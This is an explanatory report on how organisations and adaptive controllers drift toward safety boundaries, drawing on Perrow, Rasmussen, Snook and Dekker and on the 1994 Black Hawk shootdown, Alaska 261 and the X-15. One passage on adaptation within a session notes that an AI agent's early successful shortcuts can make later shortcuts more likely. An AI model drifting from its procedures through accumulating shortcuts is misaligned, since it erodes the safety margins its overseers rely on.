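# Practical drift and migration toward safety boundaries in adaptive control systems

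## What drift is and how an adaptive controller works

Drift, in safety science, is the gradual movement of a working system away from the conditions its designers planned for and toward the point where it can fail. Researchers developed the idea to explain accidents in organisations such as shipping lines, hospitals and space agencies, where many people make small changes that look sensible over the years and nobody chooses the end result. An adaptive controller is a machine that changes its own settings or model using data gathered while it runs. These updates might also move a system toward a safety boundary, with no human decision at each step. In this report, such movement is called machine-driven drift.

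A steam boiler illustrates the basic terms. It is manageable only while it contains both steam and liquid water, because steam compresses when the pressure changes and water hardly does. Nuclear operators say that a boiler completely full of water has "gone solid". *Going solid* (Cook and Rasmussen, 2005) explains that the boiler's behaviour then changes suddenly, making it hazardous and hard to control. The boiler's operating envelope is the range of conditions in which its designers built and approved it to run, including a band of water levels. A safety boundary is a limit beyond which operators may lose control or harm may follow. The boiler has an upper boundary at the water level where the steam space disappears, and a lower one where too little water lets the metal overheat. The safety margin here is the distance between the present water level and the upper boundary. A boiler that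 runs a little fuller than it did last month still makes steam, so operators may not be able to tell from its output alone that the margin has shrunk.

### Perrow's chart

The sociologist Charles Perrow developed normal accident theory after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. His encyclopedia entry on the theory, *Accidents, Normal*, sorts systems by two properties, interactive complexity and tight coupling. Interactive complexity is how much parts can affect one another in unplanned and hard-to-see ways. It grows when parts sit close together, share connections or feed back into one another, and when operators have to infer the system's state from indirect readings. A chemical plant that uses waste heat from one stage to warm another is more interactively complex than an assembly line. Tight coupling is a lack of slack. In a tightly coupled system, steps cannot wait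 or change order, only one method reaches the goal, and a disturbance in one part spreads quickly to the others.

Crossing the two properties gives a chart with four cells.

| | Linear interactions | Complex interactions |
|---|---|---|
| Tight coupling | Dams, rail transport | Nuclear plants, chemical plants, aircraft, space missions |
| Loose coupling | Assembly lines, trade schools | Universities, multi-goal government agencies |

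Perrow predicts that in systems in the top-right cell, two or more small failures will sooner or later combine in a way that no designer or training manual anticipated, and the combination will spread before anyone can work out what is happening. At Three Mile Island, four failures coincided. Three had happened before, and operators could easily have handled any of the four by itself. A dam can also fail catastrophically, but usually because a component broke, which engineers can understand. A university has many surprising interactions but enough slack to absorb them, since somebody can stand in for an absent teacher.

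Perrow used "normal" to mean inescapable. He thought such accidents were rare, but he did not think better management would remove them, partly because tight coupling and complexity call for opposite kinds of management. Tight coupling needs fast central command, while complexity needs people on the spot who are free to work out what is going on. He therefore proposed redesigning the most dangerous systems, scaling them back or abandoning them.

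Perrow's chart is hard to apply to a learning controller because it gives each system a position, and drift is a change of position. Perrow did allow for movement. Air traffic control became less tightly coupled once separation rules and narrow routes were feasible, and Perrow thought that most systems that began in the dangerous cell had found ways out of it. But systems can also become more tightly coupled, and quickly. Cook and Rasmussen describe a large American hospital where a patient near the end of surgery could not go to the recovery room because a bed there held someone who belonged in intensive care, the intensive care bed held someone fit for an ordinary ward, and the ward bed held a man waiting for a relative to take him home. Hospitals are usually loosely coupled, but this one had filled up, and for about five weeks a delay in discharging one patient could hold up an operating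 theatre. Changes in coupling over time are also central to later writers' objections to Perrow and to Scott Snook's idea of practical drift, the slow separation of daily practice from written procedure.

### Rasmussen's model of migration

Perrow thought people made large, avoidable mistakes at both Bhopal and Chernobyl, and he did not count either disaster as a normal accident. Jens Rasmussen, the Danish safety scientist who co-wrote the hospital paper, looked at the court reports on both disasters. In *Risk management in a dynamic society* (1997), he attributed them to a gradual, systematic migration of whole organisations toward accident under pressure to cut costs.

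The model behind that claim represents the way people currently do the work as a point moving within a space enclosed by three boundaries. Beyond the first, the organisation fails economically, and beyond the second, the workload is more than staff will accept. The third is the boundary of acceptable performance, or safety boundary, and crossing it may lead to an accident if the step is irreversible.

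Managers push the point away from economic failure, which creates what Rasmussen called a cost gradient. Staff look for easier ways to do the job, which creates an effort gradient. Both gradients push the point toward the remaining side, where the safety boundary lies. The point also jitters because written procedures leave many choices open, no two days are alike, and people try things. Rasmussen compared this local variation to the Brownian motion of molecules in a gas. The variation has no preferred direction on its own, but it produces many small experiments, and the two gradients mean that people tend to keep the cheaper and easier ones.

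Rasmussen drew safety campaigns as a counter-gradient opposing the drift toward the safety boundary. Campaigns work only while someone sustains them, because the pressures toward the boundary never stop. Widening the safety margin may not solve the problem either, since people are likely to adapt and use up the extra room. Rasmussen thought it more promising to make the boundary visible and let people practise near it.

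The migration goes unnoticed partly because engineers protect hazardous systems with several layers of defence, so that no single failure matters. When someone bypasses one layer, the others hold, so the bypass looks harmless and becomes routine. Whether it is harmless depends on what people in other departments have done to their own layers, and nobody involved can see all the layers. Rasmussen's example was the ferry that capsized off Zeebrugge in 1987. Excess passenger numbers, overloaded lorries, berth design and time pressure on the crew all contributed, and each was the responsibility of a different group of people, most of them trying to keep costs down. Preventing the final mistake would probably have delayed the accident only until some other ordinary variation triggered it.

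Cook and Rasmussen added the idea of a marginal boundary, a working limit that people set some way inside the safety boundary. They need one because an organisation rarely knows where its safety boundary lies, since only accidents give unambiguous information about that. When operations stray past the marginal boundary and no accident follows, it tends to creep outward. The organisation can then operate for years within what it considers safe while its real margin shrinks.

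These accounts are persuasive as descriptions of organisations that had accidents, but weaker as forecasts, because the evidence comes mainly from disasters. Perrow made a similar complaint about accident investigations, that nobody studies the plants where the same conditions were present and nothing went wrong. Some organisations presumably migrate part of the way toward the safety boundary and stop.

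A simulation can at least test whether the mechanism is coherent. In *Dynamic Safety Modelling for Ship Management Performance*, Nizar, Nakamura and colleagues (2022) extended Morrison and Wears's computer model of Rasmussen's theory. In the model, each excursion that ends without an accident lowers the working safety limit. This reduces the pressure to be careful and lets operations drift further. Efficiency targets tighten in the same self-reinforcing way. Nizar and colleagues added ships' crews who take shortcuts that managers ashore may not see. Over 15 simulated years, the model produced an average of 13.1 accidents across 100 runs when managers missed the crews' real excursions and 7.8 when they saw them. When managers missed them, accidents averaged 0.40 in one-year runs and 0.87 a year in 15-year runs, which is consistent with a margin that shrinks over time.

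These figures show that Rasmussen's loops are enough to produce drift even when no actor in the system is reckless. They do not measure how fast any real fleet drifts, because the quantities are assumed and have no physical units. With better information, more than half of the simulated accidents still occurred.

In *System Effects*, the sociologist Diane Vaughan describes normalization of deviance as the process by which an organisation comes to accept a departure from expected performance as normal because nothing terrible has followed. NASA's engineers repeatedly found erosion in the O-rings, the rubber seals between segments of the space shuttle's booster rockets. Each safe return strengthened the belief that the erosion was tolerable, until Challenger and its crew of seven were lost in January 1986.

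The night before that launch, engineers at the company that built the boosters advised against flying below 53°F. The temperature at liftoff was 36°F, according to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*. The engineers had a rough idea of where the boundary lay but lacked the data to persuade managers that flying was unsafe.

Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026) apply Vaughan's concept to AI in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*. They argue that the leading AI laboratories show the same pattern, with commercial pressure in place of launch schedules and a run of uneventful releases in place of safe returns. They discuss drift in the organisation that builds the machine, but whether the machine can drift by itself depends on how its updates work.

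### Feedback and the update rule

A feedback controller measures something, compares the measurement with a target and acts on the difference. In the boiler, a sensor reads the water level and the controller subtracts the reading from the target. The difference is called the error, and it determines how far the feedwater valve opens. The gain is the number that converts error into valve movement. A low gain makes the boiler respond slowly, while a high gain makes the valve overcorrect, so the level swings up and down. In an ordinary controller, an engineer sets the gain and it stays fixed.

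An adaptive controller wraps a second loop around the first. Annaswamy and Fradkov (2021), in *A Historical Perspective of Adaptive Control and Learning*, trace the motivation to aircraft autopilots of the 1950s, when high-performance aircraft began to fly in too wide a range of conditions for one fixed set of gains. The inner loop flies the aircraft. The outer loop compares the aircraft's response with a reference response and changes the inner loop's settings to shrink the gap. Most versions of the outer loop use some form of this rule:

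new setting = old setting + step size × error × signal

The error may be the gap between the result and the target, or the result and a prediction. The signal is a measured quantity that indicates how the setting contributed to the error, and so which way to move the setting. Annaswamy and Fradkov write the continuous version as dθ/dt = −k·e·φ, where θ is the setting, k the step size, e the error and φ the signal. The minus sign is there because they subtract the target from the result. In the MIT rule of 1958, the earliest well-known version, the signal is the rate at which the error changes as the setting changes. *Control-oriented meta-learning* (2022) points out that this makes the rule essentially gradient descent on the squared error, which means the setting moves in the direction that reduces the squared error fastest. Engineers train neural networks by the same basic method.

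Suppose the boiler's controller stores an estimate of how strongly the valve affects the water level. The estimate is 1 millimetre a minute for each per cent of extra opening, but the true value is 2. When the valve opens by 3 per cent, the controller predicts a rise of 3 millimetres a minute, and the sensor measures 6. The error is 3, and the signal, which is the valve movement, is also 3. With a step size of 0.05, the new estimate is 1 + 0.05 × 3 × 3 = 1.45. Repeating the movement raises the estimate to about 1.70, and further repetitions bring it closer to 2. If the valve had not moved, the signal would have been zero and the estimate would have stayed at 1, however wrong it was. This is why control engineers worry about excitation, which is variation in a system's signals rich enough to reveal its true behaviour, and about bursting, a sudden episode of large errors after a long quiet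 period.

The rule does not include the distance to the safety boundary, so an update that brings the boiler closer to its target counts as an improvement even if it reduces the safety margin. This closely resembles Rasmussen's picture: both have a gradient, a supply of small variations, and no built-in counter-pressure. Rasmussen, who started out in control engineering, wanted people to treat risk management as a feedback loop too, and warned that "no control system will perform better than its measuring channel". A controller cannot respond to the margin if its measuring channel carries the error but not the margin.

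This does not make drift inevitable. A designer can add the boundary to the quantities that the controller responds to, which is much harder to do for a tired crew on a tight timetable. Control theorists have also proved that, for large families of adaptive controllers, the error shrinks and the signals stay within bounds. Annaswamy and Fradkov's history gives reason for some caution about how widely those proofs apply. The MIT rule could become unstable, especially when there was enough lag between measuring the error and adjusting the setting. Researchers replaced it with rules built around stability proofs, but by the early 1980s they had found that those rules could also fail when disturbances arrived or when the real system had dynamics that the model left out.

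Adaptive control prioritizes reaching the target over finding the true parameters, according to *Accelerating Adaptive Systems via Normalized Parameter Estimation Laws* (2025). *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Control* (2026) counts it as an achievement that many adaptive controllers track their targets well without ever fully identifying the system they control. For most purposes it is, but it also means that good performance is poor evidence that the controller's internal model of the system is accurate.

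### Four kinds of adaptation

Machines adapt at very different speeds, and the speed affects who could notice a drift in time to stop it.

Automatic gain adjustment is the fastest, often working within seconds. The controller raises or lowers one or a few multipliers according to how the system has just responded, and may not need a detailed model of the system. A human operator sees the resulting behaviour but may never see the gain.

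Online parameter estimation usually takes somewhat longer, because the controller has to gather evidence about the system before its estimates settle, as in the boiler example. It then computes its actions from those estimates, as the self-tuning regulators of the 1970s did. These designs rely on the certainty equivalence principle, which means that the controller treats its latest estimate as the true value. It therefore acts directly on wrong estimates too, with no allowance for uncertainty unless a designer adds one.

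Periodic retraining happens over weeks or months. Engineers collect data from a deployed model, refit the model to the data and put the new version into service. *Control-oriented meta-learning* notes that the computation needed to train a complex model hinders quick updates inside a control loop, which is part of the reason for working in batches. Retraining is a borderline case of machine-driven drift. Somebody usually decides to retrain, or at least sets the schedule, but nobody chooses the new parameter values one by one, and the data often come from a period when the old model's outputs were already affecting events.

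Adaptation within a session does not fit the ordering by speed and involves no update rule of the kind above. An AI agent built on a language model can work for hours with its parameters frozen, while the text it works from grows to include instructions, results of earlier steps, error messages, and notes from other agents. Each new action depends on this text, so a shortcut that succeeded early in a task can make similar shortcuts more likely later. The effect normally disappears when the session ends, unless the agent has saved notes for the next one.

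## The 1994 Black Hawk shootdown: coupling that changed over time

On 14 April 1994, after three years without an accident, two US Air Force F-15 fighters shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq, killing all 26 people aboard. Snook, an army officer with a doctorate in organizational behavior, developed the idea of practical drift to explain how it happened. The drift in this case was entirely human. The shootdown is hard to place on Perrow's chart because the coupling between the fighters and the helicopters changed. On most days they hardly affected one another, but for a few minutes that day the helicopters' survival depended on what the fighter pilots knew.

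### How it happened

After the 1991 Gulf War, the United States and its allies barred Iraqi aircraft from the far north of Iraq to protect Kurdish refugees, in a mission called Operation Provide Comfort. Each day, fighters searched this no-fly zone before other aircraft went in. Army helicopters carried people and supplies to Kurdish villages, and the crew of an AWACS, a large radar aircraft, tracked and directed the traffic.

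Leveson, Allen and Storey, in *The Analysis of a Friendly Fire Accident using a Systems Model*, reconstruct the events leading up to the shootdown. The helicopters entered the zone first, reported to the AWACS and landed at Zakhu, a town just inside it. Half an hour later they took off for Irbil, deep in the zone. A controller on the AWACS resumed tracking them, but their radar returns faded when they flew into mountainous terrain, and the letter H that marked them as helicopters disappeared from the screens. At about that time, an hour after the helicopters had entered the zone, the F-15s entered it. Two minutes later the lead pilot's radar detected a low, slow-moving contact.

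The lead pilot reported the contact to the AWACS twice. Controllers first replied that they had nothing on radar at that spot, then that they had something, but nobody mentioned friendly helicopters. The pilot also sent two kinds of coded radio query, which friendly aircraft answer automatically. One failed because the helicopters were still using the code for flights over Turkey. The other briefly produced a friendly symbol and then nothing. GAO's *Operation Provide Comfort* (1997), a review by congressional auditors, describes an Air Force analysis indicating that the fighters should have received an answer whatever code the helicopters were using. The analysts could not work out why they didn't.

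The pilots then flew past to look. GAO thought it unlikely that anyone could have made out the helicopters' markings at that speed, height and distance. The Black Hawks carried extra fuel tanks on their sides, which made them resemble the Russian-built Hinds that Iraq flew, and the pilots had trained on pictures of Black Hawks without the tanks. The lead pilot identified two Hinds and asked the wingman to confirm. The wingman answered "tally two", and each pilot shot down one helicopter. The wingman later testified that "tally two" meant only that two helicopters were in sight.

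### What people had stopped doing

By then, people had stopped following several of the rules that should have protected the helicopters, often for sensible reasons.

One AWACS controller handled aircraft on their way to and from the zone and was supposed to hand each one over to the zone's controller when it crossed the boundary, but controllers did not do this for helicopters. Helicopters usually flew only a few miles into the zone and soon left, and Leveson, Allen and Storey think crews therefore saw two handovers as wasted effort. No written procedure covered helicopters. As a result, on 14 April the zone's controller did not know that the Black Hawks were there, and the controller still in charge of them thought they were near the boundary. The pilots had given their destination by a code name, which that controller did not recognise and did not look up.

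A written order kept all allied aircraft out of the zone until the fighters had searched it. The helicopters went to Zakhu so often that they were officially exempt, but nobody had told the fighter pilots. The helicopter crews also kept using the en route radio frequency inside the zone, and did not know that the zone had its own identification code. Staff had described the choice of frequency to the mission's commander as a safety measure, because the helicopters lacked the fighters' anti-jamming radios. Nobody adjusted the fighters' procedures to match. F-15 pilots had orders to switch out of anti-jamming mode when talking to several other types of aircraft, but these orders did not cover Black Hawks.

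The rules of engagement required pilots who met an unidentified aircraft to report it to an officer aboard the AWACS, who had authority to stop an attack. Briefings had simplified these rules, and some pilots believed that they could decide for themselves whether a threat was imminent. A representative of the Air Force's accident board told GAO that making the report "may not have been common practice". Eflein's *A Case Study of Rules of Engagement in Joint Operations* opens with a 1993 statement by Air Force Secretary Sheila Widnall that flights in support of UN peacekeeping needed no special training because "Pre-mission briefings are sufficient".

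Only some of this is drift in Snook's sense. The helicopters' exemption was a deliberate decision. The radios were incompatible because the Army and the Air Force had modernised at different times. After the mission changed in September 1991, a reorganisation abolished the post that coordinated the two services without replacing it. The missing handovers and the simplified rules of engagement fit his definition better, since they seem to have become normal without anyone deciding on them.

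The commander had some reason to think that coordination was working. He regularly flew as a passenger on the helicopters, and the AWACS crew seemed to follow those flights well. He also flew F-16s, whose pilots received the helicopters' schedules, and he assumed that F-15 pilots received them too. But the head of the F-16 squadron had gone out of his way to get the schedules, because F-16s sometimes flew low enough to meet a helicopter. F-15s did not, so the head of their squadron had not asked for them.

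There were warnings before the shootdown. In October 1993, helicopter crews complained that fighters were locking radar onto them too often. About a week before the shootdown, F-15 pilots at first ignored an AWACS order to break off an approach to an Iraqi aircraft, and a senior officer reminded pilots of the reporting rule. Commanders also held a safety meeting that week about a series of close calls. But nobody regularly compared the two services' daily practice with what the procedures assumed. Such checks might have exposed the missing handovers and incomplete schedules before the helicopters' longer flight made them matter.

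### Snook's four states

Snook's theory of practical drift, published in *Friendly Fire* (2000), has two dimensions, situational coupling and logic of action, which Bisbey (2014) explains in *Toward a Theory of Practical Drift in Teams*. Situational coupling is how much units depend on one another at a given moment, and it can be loose or tight. The logic of action is rule-based when people follow the written procedure and task-based when they do what the immediate task seems to require. Together, the two dimensions give four possible states.

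| | Rule-based action | Task-based action |
|---|---|---|
| Tight situational coupling | Designed (stable) | Failed (unstable) |
| Loose situational coupling | Engineered (unstable) | Applied (stable) |

An organisation starts in the designed state. Planners imagine the worst case, in which every unit depends on every other, and write long, interlocking procedures to cover it. They tend to write too many rules because nobody wants to be blamed for an accident that a missing rule might have prevented.

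When people start working under these procedures, the organisation enters the engineered state. The worst case hardly ever arises, and experienced staff can see that many of the steps make no difference on an ordinary day. Snook calls this state unstable because people are following rules designed for tight coupling in a situation that is loosely coupled, so they always have a reason to stop following them.

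Practical drift moves the organisation into the applied state, in which each unit has dropped the steps it does not need and settled into habits that suit its own work. Because practice now matches the situation, this state is stable and can last for years, and each uneventful day makes the habits seem more legitimate.

The system enters the failed state when an unusual event makes the units depend on one another while they are still acting on local habits. They have no time to relearn the written procedure, and each unit assumes that the others are following the rules, though it has stopped following some of them itself. The officer aboard the AWACS expected the F-15 pilots to ask before they fired. The pilots had been hearing all morning that no friendly helicopters were in the zone, and they expected someone to tell them if that was wrong.

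Drift does no harm in the applied state because many procedures exist only to coordinate one unit with another. If a helicopter stays near the boundary and never meets a fighter, it does not matter which controller is in charge of it. Practice can therefore move far from procedure without reducing the safety margin that day. The margin shrinks when the coupling tightens, possibly all at once. By contrast, when the boiler runs a little fuller each month, every step reduces the margin.

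After a failure, organisations tend to write even stricter procedures, which returns them to the designed state and starts the cycle again. The American military took hundreds of corrective actions after the shootdown. Some of these would probably resist drift better than extra rules, because they gave people information without asking them to do more. For example, the daily flight orders began to list the helicopters' flight times, and the Black Hawks received new radios.

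Leveson, Allen and Storey reject part of Snook's reconstruction. Snook attributed the missed handover to a broken computer terminal, which had separated two controllers who normally sat side by side. They point out that controllers kept charge of helicopters even when in their usual seats. If they are right, drift contributed even more to the failure than Snook supposed.

### Can coupling change?

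Snook's theory makes sense only if coupling can change while the organisation stays the same. During Operation Provide Comfort, the coupling changed within an hour, when the helicopters flew deeper into the zone than usual and the fighters arrived to search it.

A full hospital changes in a similar way, though more slowly. In one case Cook and Rasmussen describe, staff gave a patient a general anaesthetic and then cancelled the operation because the person in the intensive care bed the patient would need afterwards had become too ill to move. Staff routinely began surgery expecting a bed to come free. That habit belongs to Snook's applied state. It saved time and did little harm while the hospital had spare beds, but it became dangerous once there were none.

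Cook and Rasmussen also explain why the coupling tightened. Managers had removed spare capacity because a fuller hospital spreads its fixed costs over more patients. In this account, pressure to save money both pushes the hospital toward the safety boundary, as in Rasmussen's model, and removes the slack that would have kept a disturbance small. Staff made matters worse by protecting their own units. For instance, they reported an empty bed as still being cleaned, or kept a recovered patient in intensive care to hold the place for somebody else. These tricks made sense for each unit and helped keep the hospital full. Cook and Rasmussen claim only that a full hospital makes accidents more likely and harder to foresee, not that it directly produces them.

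Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009), in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, criticise Perrow from an engineering perspective. They argue that designers choose how tightly to couple a system, so it makes little sense to give a whole industry one position on Perrow's chart. In air traffic control, designers loosened the coupling with the separation rules that Perrow mentioned and by dividing the sky into sectors that hardly interact. Spacecraft designers also favour loose coupling, although Perrow placed space missions among the tightly coupled systems.

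They add that the chart predicts accident rates badly. Nobody had accidentally detonated a nuclear weapon in more than 60 years, and commercial aircraft crash very rarely, but Perrow put both in the dangerous cell. Mining ranks fairly low on the chart but has a terrible safety record. They also cite the many accidents at chemical plants, but this counterexample is weaker because he put them in the dangerous cell too. Perrow admitted in a footnote that he might have inferred how complex and tightly coupled some systems were from how often they had accidents, and then looked for evidence to match. If he did, the chart cannot also explain those accidents.

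The Australian sociologist Andrew Hopkins argued that even Three Mile Island was not a normal accident. He attributed it to management failures, especially in passing on information. If he is right, Perrow's theory loses its main example.

A second group of researchers, the high reliability theorists, studied organisations with unusually good safety records, such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control. They concluded that the right habits and culture can prevent the accidents that Perrow thought inevitable. Leveson, Dulac and colleagues are not convinced either. The researchers had watched carriers in peacetime, when a captain could delay or divert flights in bad weather. A carrier has much less slack in wartime, so its good record partly reflects how loosely coupled it was when they studied it.

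In 2009 Shrivastava, Sonpar and Pazzaglia argued that normal accident theory and high reliability theory only seem to conflict because each describes accidents at a different point in a system's life. Perrow rejected this in a short reply. He maintained that complexity and coupling do not depend on how long a system has been running, and that normal accidents will happen however good an organisation's practices are. He also thought that high reliability theory could not explain these accidents, so he saw little to gain from merging it with his own theory.

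Perrow has a good case here. He always said that normal accidents were rare, so a long safe record is weak evidence against him. His theory also doesn't require coupling to be tight every day. From the start of Operation Provide Comfort, armed fighters and transport helicopters used the same airspace, and the fighter pilots relied on the AWACS crew for the helicopters' current positions. The design allowed tight coupling from the beginning, and ordinary variation in the flights determined when it occurred. Likewise, a hospital can always fill up if its operating theatres, intensive care unit and wards depend on the same beds. On this view, Snook's account and Cook and Rasmussen's both describe how hidden coupling becomes visible in a system whose underlying structure stays fixed.

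The shootdown also supports Perrow's doubts about redundancy, the practice of adding backups in case something fails. The AWACS carried controllers, a surveillance team, an officer with authority over the fighters and a "shadow crew" of experienced staff to guide the newcomers. During the flight, one of the shadow crew was on a break in the galley and another was napping. Afterwards, the surveillance team and the controllers each said the other had been responsible for unknown aircraft in the north. The extra people had made it less clear who was in charge. Leveson, Dulac and colleagues agree that redundancy can backfire like this, but they note that designers have better options, such as removing a hazard or reducing the coupling.

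Perrow's defence works for the coupling that a design permits. It is less useful for judging whether a system is more dangerous today than it was last month, which depends on how much of that coupling is active and what habits people have formed since. It also relies on the design staying fixed, which is reasonable to assume for a hospital's stock of beds but less so for an adaptive controller. Updates to such a controller can change how strongly it reacts to a disturbance, or which signals it reacts to, so even the tightest coupling that the system permits may change over time.

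### Dekker's drift into failure and the problem of hindsight

In Snook's account, practice drifts away from written procedure. Dekker's *Why we need new accident models* describes a case in which the written procedure drifted too. Dekker's term "drift into failure" covers much the same movement as Rasmussen's migration.

In 2000, Alaska Airlines flight 261, an MD-80, crashed into the Pacific off California. Part of its tail moved up and down on a nut that travelled along a threaded rod called the jackscrew. Without enough grease, the thread inside the nut wears away, and once the thread is gone the pilots cannot control the aircraft's pitch. The time between lubrications had grown in small steps.

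| Date | Flight hours between lubrications |
|---|---|
| Mid-1960s, manufacturer's advice | 300–350 |
| 1985 | 700 |
| 1987 | 1,000 |
| 1991 | 1,200 |
| 1994 | 1,600 |
| 1996 | about 2,550 |

A second safeguard had weakened over the same years. Technicians measured wear by checking how much the nut could move on the screw. The manufacturer had recommended this check every 3,600 hours, but by 1996 the airline's interval was about 9,550 hours. Technicians would therefore find wear later, even though longer gaps between lubrications had made it more likely.

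Dekker stresses that nobody broke a rule when extending these intervals, and that the regulator agreed to the changes in the wear checks. The savings were immediate and easy to count, but the loss of safety was hard to measure. Incident reports did not help because people report departures from what is normal. A check that was thousands of hours late might have counted as an incident in 1985, but by 1996 the same delay was part of the schedule. An audit of whether staff were following the written intervals would have missed the problem for the same reason.

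Dekker criticises most accident models as static because they identify the holes in an organisation's defences without explaining how the holes formed. According to *Disaster Incubation*, a blog essay on the history of these ideas, Dekker similarly criticises the earlier accident theorists Barry Turner and James Reason in his later book for concentrating too much on the broken component.

Critics can fairly say that Dekker's own account depends on hindsight. Several of the steps in the table came from lengthening the intervals for a whole package of maintenance checks, and presumably most of the other parts covered by the package never caused a crash. Someone who starts from the wreckage will pick out the jackscrew and see a steady slide toward disaster, but in 1995 the maintenance programme as a whole might have looked like an airline sensibly cutting unnecessary work. Bisbey, who is sympathetic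 to Snook, concedes that everything researchers knew about practical drift in 2014 came from accident investigations.

Hindsight also leaves a lot of room to choose an explanation. Leveson, in *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems*, gives the example of an American Airlines jet that crashed near Cali, Colombia, in 1995. A pilot asked for clearance to approach via a radio beacon called Rozo and then typed R into the navigation computer, which selected a different beacon and turned the aircraft toward mountains. Leveson lists seven explanations for why the pilot typed R after asking for Rozo, all of which fit the facts, including haste, poor training, a confusing display and inconsistent charts.

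Officials told GAO that F-15 pilots were poorly disciplined and had an intense rivalry with F-16 pilots, which may have made the lead pilot in the shootdown hurry to fire. Snook gave more weight to drilled reflexes and to the rare chance of combat in peacetime. The pilots' evidence cannot settle which factors mattered more, because they faced possible charges of negligent homicide and their accounts a week after the event differed significantly from their first ones. The lead pilot had also forgotten to switch on the cockpit recording.

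The theory can also be hard to refute. If an organisation departs from its rules and has an accident, a drift theorist can attribute the accident to drift. If no accident follows, the theorist can say that the organisation may still be in the applied state, with the accident yet to come. Leveson's treatment of the 1984 Bhopal disaster has a similar weakness. Like Rasmussen on the Zeebrugge ferry, she argues that something else would have caused the disaster if a worker had not left out one safety device while washing pipes. This is plausible, especially since a similar leak had occurred the year before with much milder results, but it is very difficult to test because nobody can observe what would have happened otherwise.

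Hindsight does not explain everything, though. The maintenance intervals were on paper years before the crash, and the helicopter crews complained six months before the shootdown. The movement was real, and people mainly needed hindsight to know that it was toward an accident. At Alaska Airlines, even the direction was partly measurable in advance. In 1997 technicians found that the play between nut and screw was 0.040 inches, the permitted limit. A later check gave a better figure, and the aircraft went back into service. Nobody had to record these measurements over time, and the manufacturer had never asked to see them. A simple graph of the wear might have shown the margin shrinking.

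Researchers could also test at least one prediction of Snook's theory before an accident. Departures from procedure should do little harm while units are loosely coupled and much more when the units suddenly come to depend on one another. Researchers could measure the gap between practice and procedure in many hospitals, wait for a winter surge to fill the beds, and compare rates of harm. If the hospitals with the widest gaps did no worse than the others, that would count heavily against Snook's theory. When Bisbey reviewed the literature in 2014, there was still no direct empirical research on practical drift.

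## The X-15 aircraft: a controller built to run near its stability limit

On 15 November 1967, the X-15, an American rocket plane, broke apart in flight, killing its pilot, Major Michael Adams. *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (Dennehy, Orr and colleagues, 2014) describes this as the first and only accident to kill the crew of an aerospace vehicle with an adaptive flight control system. In the Iraq case, people's habits had drifted while the machines stayed the same, but the X-15's controller itself changed how strongly the aircraft reacted to a disturbance, without a human deciding on each change.

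A B-52 bomber carried the X-15 to about 45,000 feet and released it. The pilot fired the rocket engine, climbed, and glided down to land about 12 minutes later. The highest flights went above 350,000 feet, where there was almost no air for the tail surfaces to push against and the pilot had to steer with small rockets called reaction controls. At low altitude and high speed, a slight movement of the tail surfaces turned the aircraft sharply. A gain that suited one condition was badly wrong for the other. On two of the three X-15s, the pilot selected the gains. The third, which Adams flew, had the MH-96, an adaptive controller made by Minneapolis-Honeywell.

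### How the MH-96 set its gain

When the pilot moved the stick, an electronic model calculated how fast the aircraft should rotate. The controller took the difference between this desired rate and the actual rate, called the error, and multiplied it by the gain to move the tail surfaces.

With a high gain, the aircraft follows the model closely whatever the air is doing. In a simplified steady state, let K be the gain and G the rate of rotation that one unit of tail movement produces. Then:

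actual rate = desired rate × KG ÷ (1 + KG)

If KG is 9, the aircraft achieves 90 per cent of the desired rate, and it still achieves 82 per cent if thinner air halves G. If KG starts at 1, the same change cuts the achieved rate from 50 per cent of the desired rate to 33 per cent. A controller that doubles K whenever G halves keeps KG constant, and therefore the response too.

Designers cannot set the gain as high as they like, because the tail takes time to move. Above a certain value, the critical gain, this delay makes each overcorrection larger than the last. The gain margin is how much further the gain could rise before reaching that value, and engineers normally leave a large one. Thompson and Welsh (*Flight Test Experience with Adaptive Control Systems*, 1970) explain that the MH-96's designers wanted a margin of nearly zero, so that the aircraft would always have the highest gain it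 could use.

A component called the gain changer adjusted the gain by detecting the first signs of oscillation. A filter picked out movement at the frequency where instability would begin, and the gain changer compared the size of that movement with a preset level. A motor raised the gain if the movement was below that level and lowered it if the movement was above.

The critical gain is high when the tail has little effect and low when it has a lot, so the controller adjusted to air conditions by finding this gain, without measuring the conditions directly. Designers did not need a table of gains for every speed and altitude, or accurate advance knowledge of the aerodynamics.

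Unlike the usual update rule, the MH-96 measured a safety margin, by repeatedly reaching a limit and backing away. But it measured only the stability limit of the loop that moved the tail, and only while the gain changer could distinguish a small oscillation from the tail's other movements. Its target was close to that limit, which left little room for measurement error, as any target beside a constraint does.

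### What 65 flights showed

The MH-96 flew 65 times between December 1961 and the accident. NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971) judges it superior to the fixed-gain system for flights out of the atmosphere. Its high gain damped the aircraft's swings early in re-entry, before the air thickened and the deceleration built up. With the fixed-gain system, swings often continued past that point, and their frequency then changed too fast for a pilot to correct them safely by hand. The MH-96 also tolerated changes to the aircraft. When a heat-resistant coating made one side of the tail an inch thicker than the other, the aircraft's handling was unaffected.

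Thompson and Welsh, however, doubted that the ordinary military aircraft then being fitted with adaptive controllers needed them. Pilots had rated the two systems about equally in most phases of flight, and fixed gains had given satisfactory handling beyond Mach 6.

The MH-96 also spent less time at the edge of stability than its design implied. *Investigation of Stability and Control Shortcomings of the North American X-15* (Lorenzo, Grandhi and Takahashi, 2025) describes it as engineered to operate at the cusp of instability. That was the intention, but NASA reported in 1971 that it "did not operate near critical gain most of the time". Turbulence, electrical noise and the pilot's own stick movements all produced some signal at the frequency the filter let through. The gain changer responded as if instability were beginning and lowered the gain. Pilots seldom noticed, because even the minimum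 gain gave acceptable handling in the atmosphere.

Setting the gain too high was more dangerous. The control linkages had some play in them, like a loose steering wheel, and the play could absorb a small oscillation before it reached the tail. During re-entry the air thickened quickly and the critical gain fell, but the actual gain stayed at its maximum until something disturbed the aircraft enough to take up the slack. Tests on a ground simulator showed a milder version of this problem. With little movement to measure, the gain crept above the critical value, and the controls then shook briefly when a larger motion occurred. Engineers largely cured the shaking by slowing the servos and making the gain drop faster.

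That creeping gain is the X-15's closest example of machine-driven drift, and it resembles, on a small scale, the drift of estimated parameters in other adaptive controllers. But it happened within a single flight, and the shaking soon revealed it. The MH-96 did not retain its adjustments from one flight to the next, so it could not have drifted toward a boundary over months or years.

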